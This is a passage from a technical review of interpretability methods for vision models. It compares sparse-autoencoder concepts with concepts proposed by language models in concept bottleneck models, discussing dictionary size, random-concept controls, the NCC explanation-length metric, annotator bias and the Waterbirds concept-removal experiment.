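| BatchTopK | 512 features | rises and falls with the match | falls in larger dictionaries |
| Matryoshka | 256 features | rises and falls with the match | best at 2,048 features, but lower overall |
| TopK | 2,048 features | peaks early, then falls sharply | falls in larger dictionaries |
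| JumpReLU | 4,096 features | roughly stable | falls only at 4,096 features |

Larger dictionaries can match the labels better while responding worse to actual changes, most clearly in the TopK SAE on birds. On COCO, matches improved with dictionary size for every type of SAE and leveled off at around 512 to 1,024 features, but the response to edits later declined for three of the four types. Klotz and colleagues therefore recommend moderate dictionary sizes.

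With DINOv2, the decline was weaker. On the birds, the TopK SAE's response still fell after 256 to 512 features, but BatchTopK stayed fairly stable and Matryoshka did best at the largest sizes. On COCO, the decline was mild. So the effect depends on both the image network and the type of SAE.

A plausible explanation is that a larger dictionary has room for features that stand for particular species or kinds of scene. Such features predict labels well, but painting spots on a different bird won't activate them. This fits a result from COCO, where the feature that best matched "sports ball" in a TopK SAE with 2,048 features had only tennis-related images among its top four, one of which showed no ball. The example also shows that concepts can merge even in a fairly large dictionary, so extra features don't reliably separate things that occur together.

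These results are evidence against the assumption that more features will give better concepts, which underlies Rao and colleagues' proposal to scale SAEs up to millions of features. They don't refute it, because the conditions were very different. The bird SAEs learned from about 6,000 photographs, so the largest had fewer than two training images per feature. DN-CBM had more than 300 per feature, and a million features trained on a dataset as large as CLIP's would have about 400 each. For two of the SAE types, reconstruction of unseen birds got worse as the dictionary grew, which suggests overfitting. But on COCO, reconstruction kept improving while the response to edits declined, so overfitting is probably not the whole explanation.

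DN-CBM's SAE limits activity with an L1 penalty alone, which none of these SAEs did. The labels also cover only some of what a feature could stand for. The features matched to "orange upperparts" activated on orange birds, but in three of the four top images the orange was on the underside. The test counts this as an error, although "orange" would be a good name. An unlabeled concept gets no credit, even though discovering such concepts is one of the main reasons to use an SAE. The comparison with a linear classifier trained for each attribute is therefore more informative than the absolute scores. The classifiers did much better than the SAE features on the birds, so CLIP's embeddings contain information about these attributes that the SAEs don't isolate.

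### Can an automated score replace human judgment?

Human labels are expensive, so researchers often judge SAEs by measures that don't require them. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested whether such measures agree in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. Their SAEs took as input embeddings of image patches from DINOv2, from ViT (an ordinary image classifier) and from SigLIP, an image-text model similar to CLIP. DN-CBM uses one pooled CLIP embedding per image, so their results apply to it only indirectly.

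An explanation of a feature can be scored by how well a reader can use it to predict when the feature will be active. This method is adapted from one used for language models. Each image is divided into a 4 × 4 grid, and a vision-language model describes each square. A language model, Gemma, reads the descriptions from five images that strongly activate the feature, together with the activation in each square, and states what they have in common. It then uses this explanation to predict the activations in ten other images, five that strongly activate the feature and five random ones. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

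Gemma explained one bird feature as green vegetation, and the explanation scored 0.76. But one of the squares Gemma had used to find the explanation showed a blue and white sky, with an activation of 6 out of 10. The feature may respond to natural backgrounds in general, so a fairly high score doesn't guarantee that the explanation is complete.

Chiaburu and colleagues checked the score against human judgment by giving people the same two tasks with the images instead of descriptions. They used answers from 16 participants, who took 25 minutes on average for only two features, one for branches and one for water. Across 14 images, people's scores and Gemma's had a correlation of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). This is encouraging, but the interval is wide. Both features were also easy to recognize, so the study doesn't show how well the score works on a feature with no clear meaning.

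They then computed the explanation score and six other measures for 27 combinations of SAE type, image network and dataset. The SAEs explained at least 89% of the variance in the embeddings, but their average explanation scores were only 0.02 to 0.43. None of the other measures correlated strongly with the explanation score. Among those six measures, only three pairs had a correlation beyond ±0.6, and two of those correlations had the opposite sign from what theory predicts. For instance, sparser SAEs tended to have dictionary vectors that were more alike.

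Some of this disagreement may come from how Chiaburu and colleagues calculated the measures. Their monosemanticity score adds up the similarities between images, weighted by activation, and divides by the number of image pairs. Grandien and colleagues divide by the total weight instead. Suppose a feature is fully active on two nearly identical images out of 1,000 and inactive on the rest. It scores about 0.000002 by the first method and about 1 by the second. The first method therefore partly measures how often a feature is active, which probably helps to explain why the sparsest SAEs in Chiaburu and colleagues' study got the lowest values. Another of their measures, the share of feature pairs that are ever active on the same image, was exactly 1 in 23 of the 27 cases, so it was unlikely to correlate with anything.

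The correlations also compare averages for whole SAEs, so they don't show whether two measures would agree on which features *within* an SAE are easy to understand, and a CBM's users would need to know that. Still, the results agree with those of Klotz and colleagues that good reconstruction and sparsity are no substitute for testing features against human concepts.

### Local and global features

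A feature that matches a human concept may still rely on different evidence from what its name suggests. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, point out that a feature labeled "dog" could respond to a whole dog or just to the texture of fur. They use the term "information scope" for how much of the image a feature depends on.

One way to test whether a feature is local or global is to take the five images that activate it most and crop each one twice, with the second crop shifted one patch down and one to the right. The crops share almost all their content, but its surroundings and position differ slightly. The measure is how far the feature's activation pattern in the shared area of one crop would have to move to become the pattern in the other. The feature is classed as local if the pattern stays with the same content and global if it jumps elsewhere.

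In SAEs trained on patch embeddings from three CLIP networks, between 15% and 32% of the features were global. Many of these are most active on a few patches with unusually large embeddings, often in plain background areas, where CLIP seems to store information about the whole image. With ViT-B/16, removing the local features reduced ImageNet accuracy from 74.8% to 64.9% and more than halved the score for labeling each part of a scene. Removing the global features slightly improved both. With the largest input images, however, removing the local features raised ImageNet accuracy from 80.7% to 82.9%, so global features can be enough to classify an image.

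The measure doesn't fully distinguish a feature for whole dogs from a feature for fur. Both would stay on the dog when the crop shifts, so both would probably count as local. The measure identifies features whose location is unstable, which is related to scope but not identical to it.

One also can't apply it directly to DN-CBM, whose features have no location. The ambiguity remains and may explain names like "toaster" for a junkyard. Nearest-word naming would give a feature for toasters and a feature for their metal surface the same name if the same word were closest to both. Editing images, as the naming agent in *AnyBottle* does, could help distinguish the two. If a feature named "toaster" stays active on a close-up of the metal with no toaster in view, the name is wrong.

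## Whether discovered concepts are more faithful than language-model lists

Rao and colleagues expect concepts found inside CLIP to explain its decisions more faithfully than concepts a language model proposes. When they compare DN-CBM with models built on proposed concepts, however, they mainly compare accuracy. Here are the results with CLIP's ViT-B/16 network behind every model:

| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet | Places365 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
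|---|---|---|---|---|
| LF-CBM | 75.4 | 50.6 | 94.6 | 77.4 |
| LaBo | 78.9 | not given | 95.7 | 81.2 |
| CDM | 79.3 | 52.6 | 95.3 | 80.5 |
| DN-CBM | 79.5 | 55.1 | 96.0 | 82.1 |
| Linear probe | 80.2 | 55.1 | 96.2 | 83.1 |

The linear probe is a linear classifier trained directly on CLIP's embeddings, without concepts. DN-CBM comes within one point of the probe on every dataset and beats LF-CBM, the label-free CBM of Oikarinen and colleagues, by about four points on ImageNet. DN-CBM's lead is less consistent with the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, where LaBo did slightly better on CIFAR-10 (87.9% against 87.6%) and CIFAR-100 (69.1% against 67.5%).

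*Concepts from Representations* reports a similar advantage for PCBM-ReD, whose phrases come from SAE features. With ViT-L/14, PCBM-ReD reached 84.48% on ImageNet and 84.80% on the bird dataset CUB, compared with 83.97% and 81.90% for LaBo. It also slightly beat the linear probe on both (83.90% and 84.54%). A bottleneck can't add information about the image, so the lead over the probe must come from something else, perhaps starting the classifier's training at the text embeddings of the class names. The half-point lead over LaBo on ImageNet could have a similar cause.

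### Why accuracy cannot settle the question

Even a CBM with meaningless concepts can be accurate. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, prove this for a simplified case in which the concepts are random directions:

1. Suppose the backbone's outputs for all images lie in a flat subspace with $m$ dimensions. Each output is then $a = Uz$, where $z$ is a list of $m$ numbers and the columns of $U$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1.
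2. Let the concept layer be a matrix $P$ of random numbers with $K$ rows, one per "concept". The concept scores are $c = Pa = PUz$.
3. If $K$ is at least $m$, two different lists $z$ practically never give the same scores. One can therefore recover $z$ as $(PU)^{\dagger} c$, where † marks the pseudoinverse, a matrix that here undoes the multiplication by $PU$.
4. The original output is then $a = U(PU)^{\dagger} c$.
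5. If the original classifier computes its class scores as $Wa$, a new classifier with the weights $WU(PU)^{\dagger}$ gets exactly the same class scores from $c$.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Every image has an output of the form $(z_1, z_2, 0)$, so the outputs fill two of three dimensions. The random directions (1, 2, 5) and (1, −1, 3) give the scores

$$c_1 = z_1 + 2z_2, \qquad c_2 = z_1 - z_2$$

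which we name "pizza" and "verdict". The original classifier scores the class "dog" as $2z_1 + z_2$. This equals $c_1 + c_2$, so a classifier that gives each concept a weight of 1 reproduces the dog score for every image. For an image with the output (0.6, 0.2, 0), the explanation reads "pizza +1.0, verdict +0.4". It is faithful to the new model, because these numbers really do add up to the prediction, but the scores have nothing to do with pizza or verdicts.

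Real outputs may lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the backbone has outputs, even though they don't lie exactly in a flat subspace. If so, projecting them onto a moderate number of random directions preserves the distances between images, and a sufficiently flexible classifier can recover the class from the projections.

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this by freezing a random concept layer and training only the final classifier. As they added random directions, accuracy approached that of a model without a bottleneck on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CUB and a synthetic dataset. CBMs with real concepts, including LF-CBM, were only slightly more accurate than models with the same number of random directions.

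The proof doesn't cover DN-CBM directly, because its ReLU discards negative values. But training the SAE to reconstruct embeddings has much the same effect. Let $w_k$ be the linear probe's weights for class $k$, and give feature $j$ the weight $\omega_{kj} = w_k \cdot p_j$, where $p_j$ is its dictionary vector. The class score is then

$$\sum_j \omega_{kj}\, z_j = w_k \cdot \sum_j z_j\, p_j \approx w_k \cdot a$$

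apart from a constant for each class that comes from the SAE's bias. If the SAE reconstructs embeddings well, some classifier on its features will be nearly as accurate as the linear probe, whether or not anyone can understand the features. DN-CBM's 79.5% on ImageNet therefore indicates mainly that its SAE keeps the information that the probe uses. It is no evidence that the features are faithful to their names.

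Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, found the same weakness in models built on word lists. LF-CBM computes concept scores with one linear layer and class scores with another, and together the two are equivalent to a single linear layer. When the researchers replaced the concept list with random strings such as "psybxtfoxqxlw" or with terms from Roman law, a linear CBM still classified more than 85% of images correctly on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

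They then added a hidden layer with a ReLU to the part of the model that predicts concept scores. With this change, accuracy on ImageNet100 was 85.5% with relevant concepts and about 25 points lower with irrelevant ones. That puts accuracy with irrelevant concepts at roughly 60%, when guessing would give 1%. The extra layer makes accuracy depend more on the words, but the concept scores still carry a lot of class information when the names are meaningless.

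### Counting the concepts behind a decision

Information leakage is easier when a classifier can combine hundreds of concepts, so a fairer comparison limits every model to equally short explanations. De Santis and colleagues measure length by the number of contributing concepts (NCC). For an image $x$ and a class $r$, take the absolute size $u_k$ of each concept's contribution, which is its score $g_k(x)$ times its weight $w_{kr}$. Then count how many of the largest contributions it takes to cover 95% of the total:

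$$u_k = \left| g_k(x)\, w_{kr} \right|, \qquad n_r(x) = \min\left\{ n : \sum_{s=1}^{n} u_{(s)} \ge 0.95 \sum_{k=1}^{K} u_k \right\}$$

where $u_{(s)}$ is the $s$-th largest contribution. NCC is the average of $n_r(x)$ over all images and all classes.

Suppose six concepts contribute +2.0, −1.0, +0.6, +0.25, +0.1 and −0.05 to a class score. Their absolute values add up to 4.0, and 95% of that is 3.8. The three largest add up to 3.6 and the four largest to 3.85, so four concepts are needed to reach 95%. If the contributions on another image are +3.0, +0.9, +0.05 and −0.05, the two largest add up to 3.9, so two are enough. The NCC over these two images is the average of four and two, which is 3.

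LF-CBM instead limits the number of weights per class, which restricts a class to the same few concepts on every image. De Santis and colleagues give the example of pineapples, which ImageNet shows both peeled and growing in a field. The class may need many concepts even though each picture needs only a few, and NCC allows this. At an NCC of 5, their M-CBM gives a nonzero weight to 47 concepts on the skin lesion dataset ISIC, compared with 29 when they limit the weights to an average of five per class.

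They trained each model's final classifier with different sparsity penalties to reach an NCC of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. The comparison included LF-CBM, DN-CBM and a variant of VLG-CBM, a model from 2024. Its concepts come from a language model, and its concept labels come from Grounding DINO, an object detector that searches an image for any given phrase. "Average" below is the mean over the six NCC levels.

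| Accuracy (%) | CUB, NCC 5 | CUB, average | ImageNet, NCC 5 | ImageNet, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DN-CBM, CLIP ResNet-50 | 38.2 | 49.0 | 46.7 | 57.2 |
| DN-CBM, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 48.1 | 66.2 | 60.2 | 70.0 |
| LF-CBM | 58.1 | 71.1 | 62.2 | 69.1 |
| VLG-CBM variant | 69.1 | 72.3 | not run | not run |
| M-CBM | 73.7 | 74.2 | 72.2 | 73.6 |
| Original classifier, no bottleneck | 76.7 | | 76.2 | |

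DN-CBM reached 79.5% on ImageNet in its own paper, but it falls to 60.2% when about five concepts have to account for nearly all of a class score. Most of its advantage over LF-CBM evidently depended on longer explanations. M-CBM, whose concepts also come from an SAE, does best throughout the table, so methods that use discovered concepts rank both first and last.

The difference between DN-CBM and M-CBM may have several causes. On CUB, M-CBM uses a ResNet-18 trained to classify the 200 bird species, and on ImageNet it uses a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's labels. DN-CBM only works with CLIP, which had no such training. Training a network on the classes tends to make each class easy to pick out from a few directions. DN-CBM also learned its dictionary from general web images, whereas M-CBM's SAEs learned from each task's training images. DN-CBM's low scores therefore don't show that discovered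 concepts in general would score low.

The comparison between M-CBM and LF-CBM is cleaner because they share a backbone on each dataset. M-CBM leads by 15.6 points on CUB and 10.0 on ImageNet. But M-CBM learns its concept scores from GPT-4.1 labels, while LF-CBM learns them from CLIP similarities, and this difference may matter more than the source of the concepts. The VLG-CBM variant, like LF-CBM, starts from a language model's list, yet it beats LF-CBM by 11 points on CUB and trails M-CBM by less than five. Its longer list, with 535 concepts instead of LF-CBM's 208, may have helped. When InternVL3.5 replaced GPT-4.1 for naming and labeling, M-CBM's ImageNet accuracy at an NCC of 5 was 56.8%, lower than LF-CBM's.

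High accuracy at a low NCC means that a short list of concepts can explain most of a class score, which makes a faithful explanation much more useful. But the model being explained is M-CBM, not the original classifier it approximates. Accuracy also doesn't show whether an image with a high score for "black mask across eyes" contains a black mask.

### Replacing the concepts with random words

On CUB, De Santis and colleagues compared their random phrases, such as "bird pizza", with real concepts in M-CBM and VLG-CBM. Each model's usual annotator labeled the images.

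The original VLG-CBM with random phrases almost matched the unrestricted network at an NCC of about 1.5, because VLG-CBM assigns each concept to certain classes and looks for it only in images of those classes. If the detector can mark "bird pizza" as present only in pictures of one species, learning the concept is nearly the same as learning the species. De Santis and colleagues therefore used a class-agnostic variant in their comparison that labels every concept on all images. Its accuracy was much lower, and its real concepts did slightly better than random phrases at a low NCC.

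M-CBM's real concepts beat random phrases at an NCC between 3 and 5, but the random phrases did about as well from about 10 upward. Five of the six NCC levels behind M-CBM's 74.2% average on CUB are in that upper range, so the average is almost no evidence for its concepts. The 73.7% at an NCC of 5 is better evidence, but GPT-4.1 had reference images when it labeled the real concepts and not when it labeled the random ones, because the images would have revealed the original concepts. Part of the real concepts' lead may therefore come from the images rather than the names.

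A low NCC reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it, since random phrases still do far better than chance. De Santis and colleagues ran the random-phrase control only on CUB. They suspect that CUB and ISIC are more prone to leakage than ImageNet, where separating a thousand classes takes more information.

### How well each model predicts its own concepts

The experiment that comes closest to comparing the concepts themselves ignores the classes. De Santis and colleagues had the test images labeled too, and measured how well each model's concept scores predict the labels for its own concepts. They used ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image labeled "present" gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image labeled "absent". Guessing gives 50%.

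The table also includes the version of M-CBM that uses InternVL3.5. "Worst tenth" is the average over the 10% of concepts that each model predicts worst.

| ROC-AUC (%) | CUB, all concepts | CUB, worst tenth | ISIC, all concepts | ISIC, worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLG-CBM, class-agnostic | 62.0 | 45.6 | 73.4 | 52.9 |
| M-CBM with InternVL3.5 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 74.4 | 56.5 |
| M-CBM with GPT-4.1 | 90.0 | 79.1 | 80.6 | 67.0 |

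Discovered concepts scored 90.0% on CUB, against 62.0% for the language model's concepts, which seems at first sight to be strong evidence for discovered concepts. A network's own features are understandably easier to predict from its outputs than concepts someone proposed without examining it. For the worst tenth of the language model's concepts on CUB, the scores were slightly worse than guessing.

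But Grounding DINO labeled VLG-CBM's concepts, while GPT-4.1 labeled M-CBM's. If a detector labels "long wingbars" almost at random, no model can learn to predict its labels, even if the concept is good. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that Grounding DINO may be the weaker annotator, especially on medical images, and that they can't measure the effect without true labels.

The InternVL3.5 experiment gives a rough idea of how much the choice of annotator matters. When a different model names and labels the same discovered features, the result on CUB drops from 90.0% to 74.5%, a loss of more than half of M-CBM's lead over VLG-CBM. On ISIC it drops from 80.6% to 74.4%, which removes nearly all of the lead. InternVL3.5 also wrote more generic names, so labeling alone may not explain the drop. Still, the choice of annotator can change the result nearly as much as the choice between discovered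 and proposed concepts.

The choice of images probably also helps M-CBM. Its labeled images activate the original SAE feature either strongly or not at all, and these extremes should be fairly easy to tell apart using the same backbone's outputs. The VLG-CBM variant has labels for all images, including the doubtful ones.

These results mainly support the claim that discovered concepts are faithful to the model, because they suggest that the network represents most of the concepts M-CBM names. As evidence that the concepts are faithful to their names, the results are only as reliable as the labels. De Santis and colleagues say that a high value shows only that a concept is learnable and consistently labeled. To isolate the effect of the concepts' source, the same annotator would have to label the same images using both lists.

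### Consistent errors in machine-made labels

Wrong labels don't always ruin a concept score. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that the damage depends on whether the errors follow a pattern the backbone can detect. They call a concept layer faithful if it predicts the true concepts as well as possible on the task's own images, which corresponds to faithfulness to the name.

Let $c^*$ be the true label for a concept, $\tilde{c}$ the machine's label and $\hat{c}$ the score from a linear layer on the backbone's outputs $a$. With the usual losses, training on the machine's labels ends when

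$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{c} - \tilde{c})\, a\right] = 0$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the task's images. The same layer would also be the best possible one for the true labels if $\mathbb{E}[(\hat{c} - c^*)\, a] = 0$. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\tilde{c} - c^*)\, a\right] = 0$$

The term in parentheses is the labeling error. Labeling errors are therefore harmless if they are unrelated to the backbone's outputs; otherwise, the layer learns them along with the concept.

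For example, suppose one backbone output is 1 for two pictures of lakes and 0 for two pictures of streets, and the concept is "boat". A careless annotator adds a boat to one lake and overlooks a boat on the other, so the errors are +1 and −1 and their average product with the output is zero. A biased annotator wrongly assumes that both lakes have boats, so both errors are +1. The average product is then (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5, and the layer will learn to give pictures of water a higher score for "boat".

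Schmalwasser and colleagues measured the effect on Elements, a synthetic dataset of colored and textured shapes for which every true concept is known. In the table, "trained classifier" means that the final layer was trained on the concept scores, as usual in a CBM. "Correct rule" means that a fixed classifier combined the scores according to the concepts' names, so that red, striped and square together give the class "red striped square".

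| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy (%) | Trained classifier (%) | Correct rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| DINOv3 | 58 | 100 | 78 |
| Grounding DINO | 85 | 100 | 4 |

All four models solve the task almost perfectly when the final classifier can learn its own weights. When it uses the correct rule instead, the model trained on Grounding DINO's labels does hardly better than guessing, which would give 3%. Its concept accuracy is still 85%, probably because most concepts are absent from any one picture and the detector rarely marked any as present. Random label errors had almost no effect, even though a quarter of the labels in that set were wrong.

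Geometric shapes on a white background are unlike the photographs these vision models were trained on, so the errors are probably worse here than on ordinary images. But Schmalwasser and colleagues also compared machine labels with human ones for 50 CUB attributes, and the errors of all three models again correlated with the backbone's outputs. Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the human labels, since CUB's attribute labels are unreliable.

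They didn't test GPT-4.1, so their measurements don't show how consistent the errors in M-CBM's labels are. The mathematics still applies, because M-CBM also trains a linear layer on machine labels. If GPT-4.1's disagreements with the human labels on CUB are mostly random, the concept scores could be much better than its 69% agreement suggests. But if GPT-4.1 tends to label any bird near water as having "webbed feet", M-CBM will learn the same error, and a high ROC-AUC will not reveal it, because the test labels have that error too. De Santis and colleagues could check this with data they already have, by testing whether the backbone's outputs correlate with where GPT-4.1 and the human labels disagree.

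Proposed concepts have the same problem whenever a machine labels them. DN-CBM avoids this problem because it doesn't train on concept labels, but another result from Schmalwasser and colleagues may apply to it. They trained a concept layer on true labels for abstract patterns, then used it on the shapes in Elements. Concept accuracy fell from 98% on the patterns to 77% on the shapes, and task accuracy with the correct rule was only 21%. DN-CBM likewise learns its features on web images and uses them on birds or skin lesions, where a feature may no longer match its name.

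One can estimate this risk without concept labels by training a classifier on the backbone's outputs to tell the two sets of images apart. The concept layers carried over less well from one set to the other when the classifier could separate the sets more easily. The correlation was above 0.9 on Elements and above 0.85 in a test with birds.

### Removing concepts by name

Rao and colleagues tested DN-CBM's names more directly by using them to repair a classifier. The task was to separate land birds from water birds in Waterbirds-100, where every land bird in the training images has a land background and every water bird has water behind it. The test images also include the opposite combinations. They kept only the five largest weights for each class and sorted the concepts by name:

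| Class | Bird concepts | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Land bird | "sparrow", "parrot", "crow" | "forest", "clic" |
| Water bird | "gull", "ducks" | "landing", "beach", "canoeing" |

Then they removed one group or the other, without retraining:

| Accuracy (%) | All concepts | Only bird concepts | No bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All test images | 82.8 | 89.4 | 60.8 |
| Land birds on land | 98.6 | 96.8 | 95.0 |
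| Land birds on water | 71.3 | 86.6 | 28.5 |
| Water birds on water | 93.3 | 91.4 | 85.8 |
| Water birds on land | 57.5 | 71.3 | 28.8 |

When the classifier used only the bird concepts, its accuracy rose sharply on images with misleading backgrounds and fell slightly on the rest. With only the other concepts, it misclassified about 70% of the images with misleading backgrounds, as expected if it was now mostly classifying the background.

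The experiment confirms that the classifier uses the features its explanations list, as expected for a linear classifier with ten nonzero weights, so the explanations are faithful to the model. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides similar evidence for classifiers with far more features to choose from, using a measure that does not depend on the features' names. On ImageNet, predictions from the ten most important SAE features agreed with those from the full dictionary 62% to 88% of the time, depending on the network. With those ten removed, agreement was only 26% to 48%.

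The Waterbirds result is also evidence that the names are accurate, because Rao and colleagues used only the names to choose which concepts to remove. If the names had been arbitrary, keeping "sparrow" and "gull" while dropping "forest" and "beach" would have been unlikely to help so much. A useful control would be to keep three land-bird concepts and two water-bird concepts chosen at random. The paper doesn't report this control, which would involve only 100 combinations and no retraining.

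The evidence supports only the broad distinction between birds and surroundings. The edit would have worked just as well with the names "sparrow" and "parrot" swapped, and nobody can tell from the name what "clic" responds to. With only the bird concepts left, the classifier recognized 91.4% of water birds on water but 71.3% on land. If "gull" and "ducks" were active only on the birds themselves, the background should make little difference, so these features probably respond partly to water, and their scores are not fully faithful to their names.

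The paper doesn't include the same edit for a model built on a language-model list. But DN-CBM gained 13.8 points for water birds on land, close to the 12 points that SpLiCE, which uses a fixed vocabulary, gained from deleting forest words. Being able to repair a classifier by editing named concepts is therefore not, by itself, evidence that discovered concepts are more faithful.
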